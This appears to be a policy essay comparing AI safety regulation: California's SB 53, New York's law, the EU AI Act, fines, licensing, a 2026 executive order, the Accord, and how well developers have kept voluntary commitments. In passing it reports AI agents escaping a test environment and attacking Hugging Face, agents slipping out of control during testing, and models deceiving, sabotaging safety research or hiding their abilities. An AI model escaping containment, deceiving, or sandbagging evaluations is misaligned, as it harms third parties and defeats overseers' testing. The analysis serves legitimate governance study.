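| What must exist by release | A published safety framework and a report on the model | A published safety framework and a report on the model | Model tests, a risk assessment and safeguards |
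| Who checks | The attorney general can sue after a breach | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, with lawsuits by the attorney general | The AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

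The operations in the table are the calculations used to train a model. The European threshold is ten times lower than the American one and has no minimum revenue, so it can cover a small company with a powerful model. The American revenue threshold spares new companies the paperwork, but it also exempts a small developer that makes a dangerous model.

Both American laws let developers largely set their own standard, but SB 53 makes it harder to abandon a promise quietly. A company must publish and explain any material change to its framework within 30 days. SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about compliance, and this prohibition may matter more than the framework itself if a company has promised a great deal.

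A developer may also doubt that the state laws will last. President Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety legislation, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports. If a developer expects federal officials to overturn a law within a year, it has less reason to pay for safeguards that take two years to build.

### What a developer gets for signing the European code

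The AI Act's duties are broad, so in July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that describes one way to meet them. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework, assess each powerful new model against it, and send the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The developer also agrees to use independent outside testers, unless the model is about as safe as one already on the market or the developer can't find a qualified tester.

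Signing the Code makes compliance easier to prove. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, so they can be more certain about what officials will look for. It must also take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A developer that doesn't sign can still do business, so the benefit is like the extra points an American agency can give a bidder for passing a safety test.

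OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Companies that declined are still subject to the Act and must show by other means that they comply. The Commission warned that they might receive more requests for information.

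Meta therefore gave up a convenient way to comply, but it kept its right to sell in Europe. The Commission had little else to withhold, because the Act makes the Code voluntary. If the Commission had threatened to exclude Meta from the market for not signing, Meta could have argued that the law didn't permit this.

### How large are the fines?

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $65 billion by the end of July. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 gives SB 53's maximum fine as $1 million, which is about eight minutes of revenue at that rate. New York's $3 million fine for a later violation is about 24 minutes of revenue.

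The European maximum fine is much larger. Three per cent of $65 billion is $1.95 billion, or about eleven days' revenue. But the Commission calculates the limit from turnover in the previous financial year, when a fast-growing company may have been much smaller. If its turnover that year was $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, or about 40 hours' revenue at its current rate.

Suppose a new model would raise this company's revenue by 10 per cent, and a safety test would delay its release by a week. The delay would cost about $125 million. Even if California were certain to discover the breach and impose the maximum fine, a company that cared only about money would skip the test and save $124 million. With a possible European fine of $1.95 billion, it would do the test if it thought the chance of being fined was above about 6 per cent. If the maximum were $300 million, the chance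 would have to be above about 42 per cent.

SB 53 is slightly stronger than these figures suggest, because California can fine a company for several violations. But the state would need to prove 125 violations for the fines to match the cost of that one-week delay. The law probably relies more on embarrassment and on employees reporting breaches than on fines.

Orders that restrict sales can cost a developer more than fines. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Suppose Europe provides a fifth of the company's revenue, or about $250 million a week. Losing those sales for eight weeks would cost it about $2 billion, slightly more than the largest fine. The loss would also keep growing until the company complied, whereas it could pay a fine and go on as before.

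The Commission can use this power to obtain commitments. Before it orders a restriction, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. The developer would then be making an enforceable promise in order to stay on the market. This is close to making approval depend on safety commitments, except that the model would already be on sale.

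A regulator's threat to order a model withdrawn is harder to carry out when schools and hospitals use the model, because withdrawing it would hurt them too. A smaller order, such as a pause on new customers or on one dangerous feature, would be a more credible threat.

### What happened when drug companies promised to test later

American drug regulators already approve some drugs in return for promises. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally wants evidence that a medicine helps patients live longer or feel better. Since 1992 it has been able to approve some drugs for serious illnesses earlier, based on evidence that only suggests a benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. In return, the company promises to run another trial to confirm that the drug works.

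The Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services examined these promises in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022). The FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021, and 104 of them still had unfinished trials. For 35 of those 104, at least one trial was past its original completion date. From 2018 to 2021, Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials.

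The 35 late cases were about 13 per cent of all the accelerated approvals, not a third. Not all of them were broken promises, because some trials were late for reasons the company couldn't control. Approval itself can slow a trial, because patients who can get the drug from their doctor don't want to risk receiving a placebo in a study. But a company already selling the drug also has less reason to hurry towards a result that might take it off the market.

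Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, shows how long that can take. The FDA approved it in 2011. The follow-up trial, which reported in 2019, found no benefit. The agency proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020, the company contested the decision, and Makena stayed on sale until April 2023.

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before the agency grants accelerated approval. The law also requires companies to report on their progress about every six months, and it gives the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug when a company doesn't conduct the trial diligently. In draft guidance in 2025, the agency said it would generally consider a trial under way only if enrollment had started and the completion date was realistic.

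An AI regulator could use the same method for work that a developer can't finish before release. A promise to monitor misuse of a model is hard to check in advance, but officials can check whether the monitoring system is running and whether the developer has hired people to read its alerts. The regulator could also ask for a signed contract with an outside tester instead of a promise to find one.

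The comparison with drugs has limits. Testing an AI model for a dangerous capability may take weeks, while a drug trial can take years, so a regulator has less reason to accept a promise instead of a test result. AI tests are also less settled. The FDA and drug companies mostly agree on how to measure survival, but there is much less agreement about how well a test in a mock hospital network predicts a real attack.

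### The case for and against licensing

Under a full licensing system, a developer would need a regulator's permission to release, or perhaps to train, certain models. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested licensing for powerful models to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) discussed it as a stronger option than voluntary standards or fines. Critics mainly worry that licensing would cause delay, let companies influence their regulator, and protect the largest developers from competition.

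Delay can be expensive. The FDA aims to review a standard new drug in about ten months. If a ten-month review held back the model in the earlier example, the developer would lose about $5.4 billion in revenue, and customers would lose any benefits the model might have brought during that time. Competitors in countries without licensing could also move ahead.

Supporters reply that an AI regulator wouldn't have to copy the FDA's timetable. It could require licences only for models that approach a dangerous capability, begin its review while the developer is still training the model, and work to a legal deadline. Approving a model automatically when the deadline passes gives developers an incentive to submit thousands of pages late, but without automatic approval the regulator has less reason to hurry.

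Regulatory capture, or industry influence over regulators, is a risk because developers employ many of the people who understand advanced models. Officials may come to depend on the companies for advice or tax revenue, or hope to work for them later. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that California had attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital that year, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money had helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. This gives California a reason to go easy on both companies, although the state still sued OpenAI.

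A developer that writes its own safety framework already has more influence over the rules than it would have under most regulators, so the risk of regulatory capture is a better reason to design a licence carefully than to leave things as they are. A regulator could publish its reasons for each decision and use testers whom the developer doesn't choose or pay directly. It would also need its own technical staff. Bonta's office is building in-house AI expertise, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*.

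Licensing can favour large companies because much of the cost doesn't depend on a company's size. If an application cost $10 million, it would take 0.015 per cent of annual revenue at a company earning $65 billion and 20 per cent at one earning $50 million. An established developer might therefore welcome licensing, which is why Altman's support for it made some critics suspicious.

An exemption for small companies reduces the problem, but it works best if the risk depends on the size of the company. Today it partly does, because training the most capable models is extremely expensive. As costs fall, a company with modest revenue may be able to build a model as dangerous as today's largest. It might be better to base the licence on what a model can do and have the government pay for small companies' tests.

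The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests another objection. An official who can refuse a licence can also use that power to demand something unrelated to safety, or to punish a company for criticising the government. A licensing law could limit this by listing the permitted grounds for refusal and allowing a quick appeal. Courts might still defer to the government when it cites security reasons, as the D.C. Circuit did.

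A licence required only at release would come too late to prevent harm during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at least one of the models involved was still unreleased. Anderljung and colleagues considered licences for development as well as deployment, which could cover such tests. But the regulator would then have to supervise research inside the company, where delays and commercial secrecy are harder to manage.

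### The first allegation under SB 53

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, just over a month after SB 53 took effect. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but treated it as a "high" cybersecurity risk as a precaution. It was the first model to reach that level in the company's framework.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then said that the framework required extra safeguards for a model at this level, to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

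OpenAI said it had complied because the framework requires these safeguards only if a model combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found that the model didn't have this autonomy. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

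Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project also questioned OpenAI's evidence, because the company admitted it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. An earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led international rankings for completing tasks on its own.

If OpenAI's reading is right, OpenAI broke no promise, but it wrote an unclear rule and explained it only when the rule became inconvenient. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. California could ask a court to treat safety frameworks similarly, which would give developers a reason to write them more precisely, though they might also promise less.

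Bonta's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. This is normal for a prosecutor, but it leaves other developers unsure whether the state accepted OpenAI's reading, disagreed with it or never examined it.

### After the Hugging Face attack

The July attack led to a much stronger response. On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking it to stop prompting its models to carry out advanced hacking in internal tests "unless and until" the company showed that it could run the tests in a controlled way (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026).

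This was a precondition for testing, but the attorneys general had no permit to withhold and could only threaten to sue. They also told OpenAI to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers, which would make it easier to prove a case later. Neither Delaware nor California signed the letter.

Bonta opened his own investigation into what had gone wrong and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, less than a year after the California memorandum promised his office regular meetings and timely information about the company's operations. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI answered mostly with public material, redacted messages and its own blog posts.

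He filed that complaint on 16 November. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how carefully it tested its models. It also says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The front page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against the two named defendants, the penalty would be only $400,000. It could be far larger if the court instead counted, for example, each misleading statement or affected customer. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

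OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had worked extensively to understand the problem and would keep working with Bonta's office. In a statement to the Associated Press, he pointed to stronger safeguards and published technical reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

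The request for a court order may matter more than the money. If the state wins, a judge could require OpenAI to adopt particular safeguards before it runs dangerous tests again. That would give California some control over tests before they happen, which neither SB 53 nor the 2025 memorandum provides, though only for one company and only after an attack.

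## Should oversight talks wait until a developer has committed?

Even if a government can't deny a developer a permit, it can decline to meet with the developer until the developer makes a safety commitment, much as states sometimes set conditions for talking to each other. It could instead invite every developer and ask for commitments during the talks.

### The case for commitments first

A company that meets ministers to discuss safety looks more responsible to its customers and investors, whatever it says at the meeting. Its attendance can also delay legislation, because lawmakers may want to see what the talks produce before they vote, and the company's lobbyists will encourage them to wait.

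Suppose a proposed law would cost a developer 30 and has a 50 per cent chance of passing this year, but the chance would fall to 20 per cent if the government opened talks. The talks would then cut the developer's expected cost from 15 to 6, a saving of 9. Before agreeing to meet, the government could ask for a commitment that costs the developer up to 9. If it opens the talks without conditions, the developer gets the saving without committing to anything and has a reason to prolong the talks.

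The government could still threaten to walk out later, but walking out would be an embarrassing public failure, while postponing a first meeting attracts much less attention.

This leverage depends on the developer fearing that the law might pass. If the law had no chance of passing, the developer would gain nothing from the talks and might refuse even a condition that was easy to meet.

### The case for talking first

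Officials who haven't spoken to developers may not know what to ask for. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 was mainly about models' cyber capabilities and how criminals might use them. The Hugging Face attack came a month later. By the end of September, the companies that signed the Accord had promised that their models wouldn't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An official listing preconditions in June could easily have left that promise out.

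Engineers at the companies may have seen the danger earlier and might have mentioned it if asked. But officials learned about it from an attack, so the example doesn't show that they would have found out through talks.

Preconditions can also keep out the developers that most need watching. Suppose four of five developers already use outside testers. If the government requires outside testing before a developer can join the talks, those four can join with almost no changes, while the fifth stays away and officials learn nothing about its models. If officials invited all five without that condition, they could at least question the fifth, though they would learn little if it sent a lobbyist who declined to answer.

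### Small commitments first and larger ones later

A government can get some of the benefits of both approaches by asking for a small commitment before talks begin and larger ones at fixed dates. To join the talks, a developer might have to list the models it is training and agree to keep records of any incidents. Officials can check within days whether they have the list, and it helps them decide what to ask for next. Two months later the developer might have to give an outside tester access, and two months after that, accept limits on what it releases. Schelling's two donors use a similar approach when they take turns giving small gifts.

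A schedule of commitments can fail when the government asks for the most at the point where it has the least left to offer. Suppose the talks last three months and each month is worth 3 to the developer. The government asks for three commitments: one at the start that sets the developer back by 1, one after a month that sets it back by 2, and one after two months that sets it back by 5. It will end the talks if the developer misses a date. Over the whole schedule the developer would gain 9 and lose 8, but when the last commitment falls due, only one month of talks remains, and the developer won't give up 5 to gain 3. It does better by making the first two commitments and then leaving.

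The government can fix this by holding back more of what the developer wants until the end. If the first two months were worth 1.5 each and the last was worth 6, the developer would gain by meeting every date. In practice, the government might reserve a signing ceremony with the president or a seat on the body that writes technical standards for developers that have kept the most expensive promise.

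### What developers give CAISI

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first voluntary testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. The agreements were to give the institute access to the companies' major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to share early versions of their models so that CAISI can assess the models' capabilities and security before public release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

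Access is a good first commitment because CAISI can tell whether it has been given a model, though it may find it harder to tell whether that model is the version the company will release. The companies' announced promises cover access and testing, but they don't require a company to delay a release until CAISI has finished or to fix the problems it finds.

CAISI can therefore learn what to ask for, and the developers get expert testing with little disruption to their plans. They may also get more government business, since Tillipman expects purchasing officials to start treating such testing as a requirement. Under a staged approach, the government would next ask developers to wait for the results. It would need to give them a reason to agree, because they already get CAISI's help without promising to wait.

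### The June 2026 executive order

Trump's order, which appears on the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) page, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. It has three parts:

- A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities.
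- The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government can choose together which partners get the model early.

The 30 days end when those partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still meet the order's terms. An earlier version allowed 90 days. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the cut as the industry's "latest victory" in its effort to avoid heavier oversight.

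The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order doesn't set a safety standard that a model must meet. The designation depends on cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) concluded that the policy was about cybersecurity and national security rather than AI safety more broadly.

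On paper, the government had chosen to talk first and require nothing. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that the order was "voluntary in form" but created extensive procedures, including the classified tests and a review period run by the government. Officials could later use those procedures for compulsory reviews if Congress allowed it.

### How a voluntary review became hard to refuse

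On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Export controls normally limit who abroad can receive sensitive technology, but in this case the public lost access to both models. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to do so. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

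The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes this sequence and argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The centre, a left-leaning think tank, thinks OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, though OpenAI may also have had its own reasons for staying on good terms with the government. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made a similar point about the whole system, saying that a company cannot realistically refuse if the White House decides its model threatens national security.

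The government got OpenAI to delay the broad launch by at least 12 days, although the agencies hadn't finished the framework and OpenAI had made no public promise to wait. So an outside party can open talks without preconditions and still get a lot, provided it has a credible threat from another source. Neither CAISI's agreements nor the order contains such a threat.

However, if the government threatens restrictions without publishing rules, developers can't know what they must do to avoid being restricted. Shortly before the White House briefed companies on the framework in August, five Democratic senators asked the administration how it assessed models and why it had restricted Anthropic's. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries that a president could use the same power to let a favoured company release its model and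 hold back a competitor's. It wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure and court review.

### A framework that outsiders couldn't read

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but that the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents. On 4 August, representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House to discuss it. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that only the companies at the meeting would get the details. Officials also told them that in this round of reviews the government wouldn't test open-weight models, which a developer can't take back after release.

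It is hard to establish how much the developers shaped the framework. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta hadn't seen the details before that day's meeting. But 高 describes months of consultation, and says that attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details. Both accounts could be right if officials consulted companies on the general design and showed them the text late. The companies may then have asked for changes, but no published draft shows whether they did or what the government accepted. The cut from 90 days to 30 is better evidence of industry influence, although it concerns the order rather than the framework.

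By 10 September the administration still hadn't released the text of its AI testing framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The day before, 28 organisations had asked Trump to publish it. They ranged from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that usually opposes regulation. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the groups accept that the government may need to keep some parts secret, but ask it to disclose the standards and how the process works. They warn that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and lead to regulatory capture.

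Secrecy also makes it harder to ask for commitments. A small developer can't sensibly promise to follow terms it hasn't seen, and customers and legislators can't copy them. There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, because developers might otherwise train their models to look less capable, but that doesn't require hiding how long a review lasts or who can see the results.

### What the companies signed in September

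The Accord reversed the order by taking commitments first and leaving the details for later meetings. Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. These must cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended access to other systems.
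2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives their reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices. The document says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but only "over time".

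When six companies have the same four layers, each should face less competitive pressure to skip them. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the Accord as a step towards self-regulation that left some questions open (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Microsoft, which had agreed to let CAISI test its models, didn't sign the Accord.

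The commitments are general enough that a company could sign without changing much. Some described things the companies were already doing or had already promised, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The third layer doesn't say how much access the auditor gets, and the Accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Six companies could therefore hire six auditors that test different things. A company must fix the problems its auditor finds, but none of the four layers requires it to hold back a model in the meantime.

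The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that about ten people would watch over it. The White House hasn't announced a penalty for a company that breaks it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. It is too early to say whether the Accord has delayed legislation on liability or regulation, but it gives its signatories an argument for waiting.

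### The dates set on 3 December

Members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies again on 3 December, about nine weeks after the signing, and set dates for the main steps. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, published a Reuters summary of the White House statement.

| Step | Date | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | Whether the company has announced one |
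| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Very little, unless the company describes the team |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The auditor's name, if the company publishes it |
| Have minimum standards for internal controls | 31 January 2027 | The standards, if the company publishes them |
| Have the board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027, as an aim | Whether the company says that it met |

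The dates make the Accord easier to monitor. In October, a company without an auditor could say that it was still looking for one, but a company that still has none on 1 January will have missed a deadline. None of the dates had arrived by 4 December, so there was no compliance to measure yet. That day, Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quoted a Semafor report that still called the Accord "nonbinding".

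The companies have to hire auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the auditors to check, which is slightly odd. This could help if the auditors have a say in the standards. But a company could also meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on 30 December and giving it little to examine. The White House could have prevented this by requiring each company to publish what its auditor may examine.

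The board review is the only step the companies merely "aim" to complete. It is also the step in which people who can overrule the chief executive would receive a report on any failures.

In the earlier example, the White House gave the companies most of what it had to offer before it set any dates. They got a ceremony and the president's praise in September, and they were also going to help write the standards. If the administration had delayed the ceremony until the companies had hired auditors, it would have had something to withhold in December. But some companies might then have stayed away, and Trump had his own reasons for wanting a quick agreement while voters were worried about AI.

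The task force could still publish a list on 1 January of which companies have hired an auditor, and invite only those companies to the next meeting on standards. Neither step needs a new law, and such a small threat would be easy to carry out.

### When evaluators set the terms

Independent evaluators face the same choice as governments. They can refuse to test a model until the developer gives them enough access, freedom to publish and protection for their independence, or they can accept poor terms and hope to improve them later. They have usually been in a weak position, because a developer can release a model without them, but they can't warn anyone before the release if they haven't seen the model.

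METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 shows what an evaluator may give up for access. METR disclosed in its report that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. Readers of such a report can't tell whether the company had anything removed. In return, METR saw material that outsiders rarely get, including the model's reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before it answers. METR says it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has accepted free model access and computing credits.

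Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests whether models deceive people, had some influence but no formal power. In 2025 it examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised the company not to release it. Anthropic published that advice in its safety report, said it had largely fixed the problem and released a later version. Apollo's access let it find the problem before the public had the model, but Anthropic decided whether the fix was good enough.

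An evaluator can probably negotiate some of its terms in stages. It might accept a week with a model the first time and ask for a month once the developer trusts it, or move from outside testing to an embedded role with continuing access. But it should settle publication rights before it starts, because an evaluator that has signed a strict non-disclosure agreement and then found something alarming can't go back and ask for permission to talk about it. The agreement should cover what the evaluator may publish, how long the developer can take to review a draft, and whether the developer can remove anything other than trade secrets and security details. The evaluator should also keep the right to state publicly what access it asked for and didn't get.

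The Accord may help evaluators get better terms, since six large companies have promised to hire an auditor by the same date and few organisations have the staff to do the work. But each company chooses its own auditor, so a demanding one can lose the job to a rival that asks for less. Evaluators could publish the minimum terms that a credible audit needs, though each organisation would have to decide for itself whether to follow them, for the same antitrust reasons that limit hospitals. A customer or journalist could then compare those terms with the ones each company's auditor had accepted.

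## Have AI developers kept their safety commitments?

The Accord's first deadlines fall at the end of December 2026, so evidence on whether developers keep their commitments has to come from earlier ones. The most closely studied are those companies made to the White House in 2023.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In the September wording, which appears in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, each company made eight promises:

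1. Test models for dangerous behaviour, using its own staff and outsiders.
2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
3. Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal employees.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images.
6. Publish what each major new model can and can't do.
7. Research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
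8. Build AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer.

The promises about particular models cover only new models that are more powerful than earlier ones. The July version compared each new model with the best one anyone had released, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders might never have had to test anything. The September version compares each new model with the company's own best.

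*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises. The researchers used the White House's wording to split these into 30 smaller promises, and gave each company a point for every one that its published documents showed it had met. They counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports.

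OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 points (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic at 80 per cent, Google at 77 per cent and Microsoft at 73 per cent. Apple scored lowest, at 13 per cent. The average was 53 per cent, although the abstract of the published version by Wang and colleagues gives 52 per cent.

The companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged about 45 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something before they were scored, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the July companies' usual practices were already closer to the commitments when they signed. If so, some of the high scores reflect what those companies would have done without signing.

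The results for single items vary much more than the averages.

| What the company promised | Companies that published evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Report what people shouldn't use them for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Test for all the kinds of risk on the White House's list | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety teams | 2 |
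| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of the three available points each.

### What a low score means

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only the sixth promise required companies to publish anything, so a company could guard its weights perfectly and still score zero because it disclosed nothing. It would have some reason not to publish details of its security, because they would help a thief. Other companies may have had little to guard, since some signatories mostly don't develop models.

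A lack of public evidence is a stronger sign that a company has broken a commitment when that commitment only works if people know about it. Companies scored an average of 34 per cent for rewarding people who report flaws, and eight scored zero. Those eight probably weren't offering a reward, because one that nobody has heard of can't attract reports.

Some scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for helping people recognise AI-generated sound and images, but only eight of the sixteen made models that produce them. Those eight averaged 84 per cent. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a useful step even if the company did something that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

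The White House's wording was also ambiguous. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76 per cent of them before discussing the rest. If two careful readers disagree on about a quarter of the items, a company can often find a reading that it satisfies.

By the end of 2024, the average signatory had published evidence that it had done about half of what it promised. Actual compliance could be higher or lower. Nobody had set up a way to monitor the promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a progress report after six months.

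### The Seoul frameworks

One promise in the 2024 Seoul commitments was much easier to check. Each company that signed agreed to publish a frontier safety framework by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Of the original sixteen companies, six kept the promise in full, four kept it in part and six fell short, according to a tracker cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The Midas Project (2025), which ran the tracker, gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic. It named Meta, xAI and Mistral among the ten that missed some part of the promise.

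Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI signed three days before the deadline, as MLex (2025) reported. That made 20 signatories, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists frameworks from 12 of them. IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework is for AI that runs on its devices. The other six, 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, haven't published a framework. They include all three Chinese signatories, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that most of the companies that haven't met their commitments aren't Chinese.

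The list had changed little by July 2026. That month, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, reported that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no safety framework. It also recommended that Mistral publish a full one.

The deadline seems to have prompted the willing companies to act. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, wrote from the Paris summit that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 were launching frameworks. After the summit, the remaining companies had less reason to hurry. An earlier copy of METR's list has eleven frameworks, and METR has since added only Nvidia's.

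A published framework may also be of little use. The Seoul text, as AGORA reproduces it, calls for thresholds that can be checked for a breach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them. Cohere's framework, one of the twelve, has no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting development or deployment, according to METR's comparison.

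Asking the companies does not help much either. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) gives two companies its top rating, for substantially putting a framework into practice, but the rating is based on their own answers to a survey.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into safety levels and set out the protections each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's protections in place in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's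 safety work falls behind.

Anthropic dropped this pledge in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

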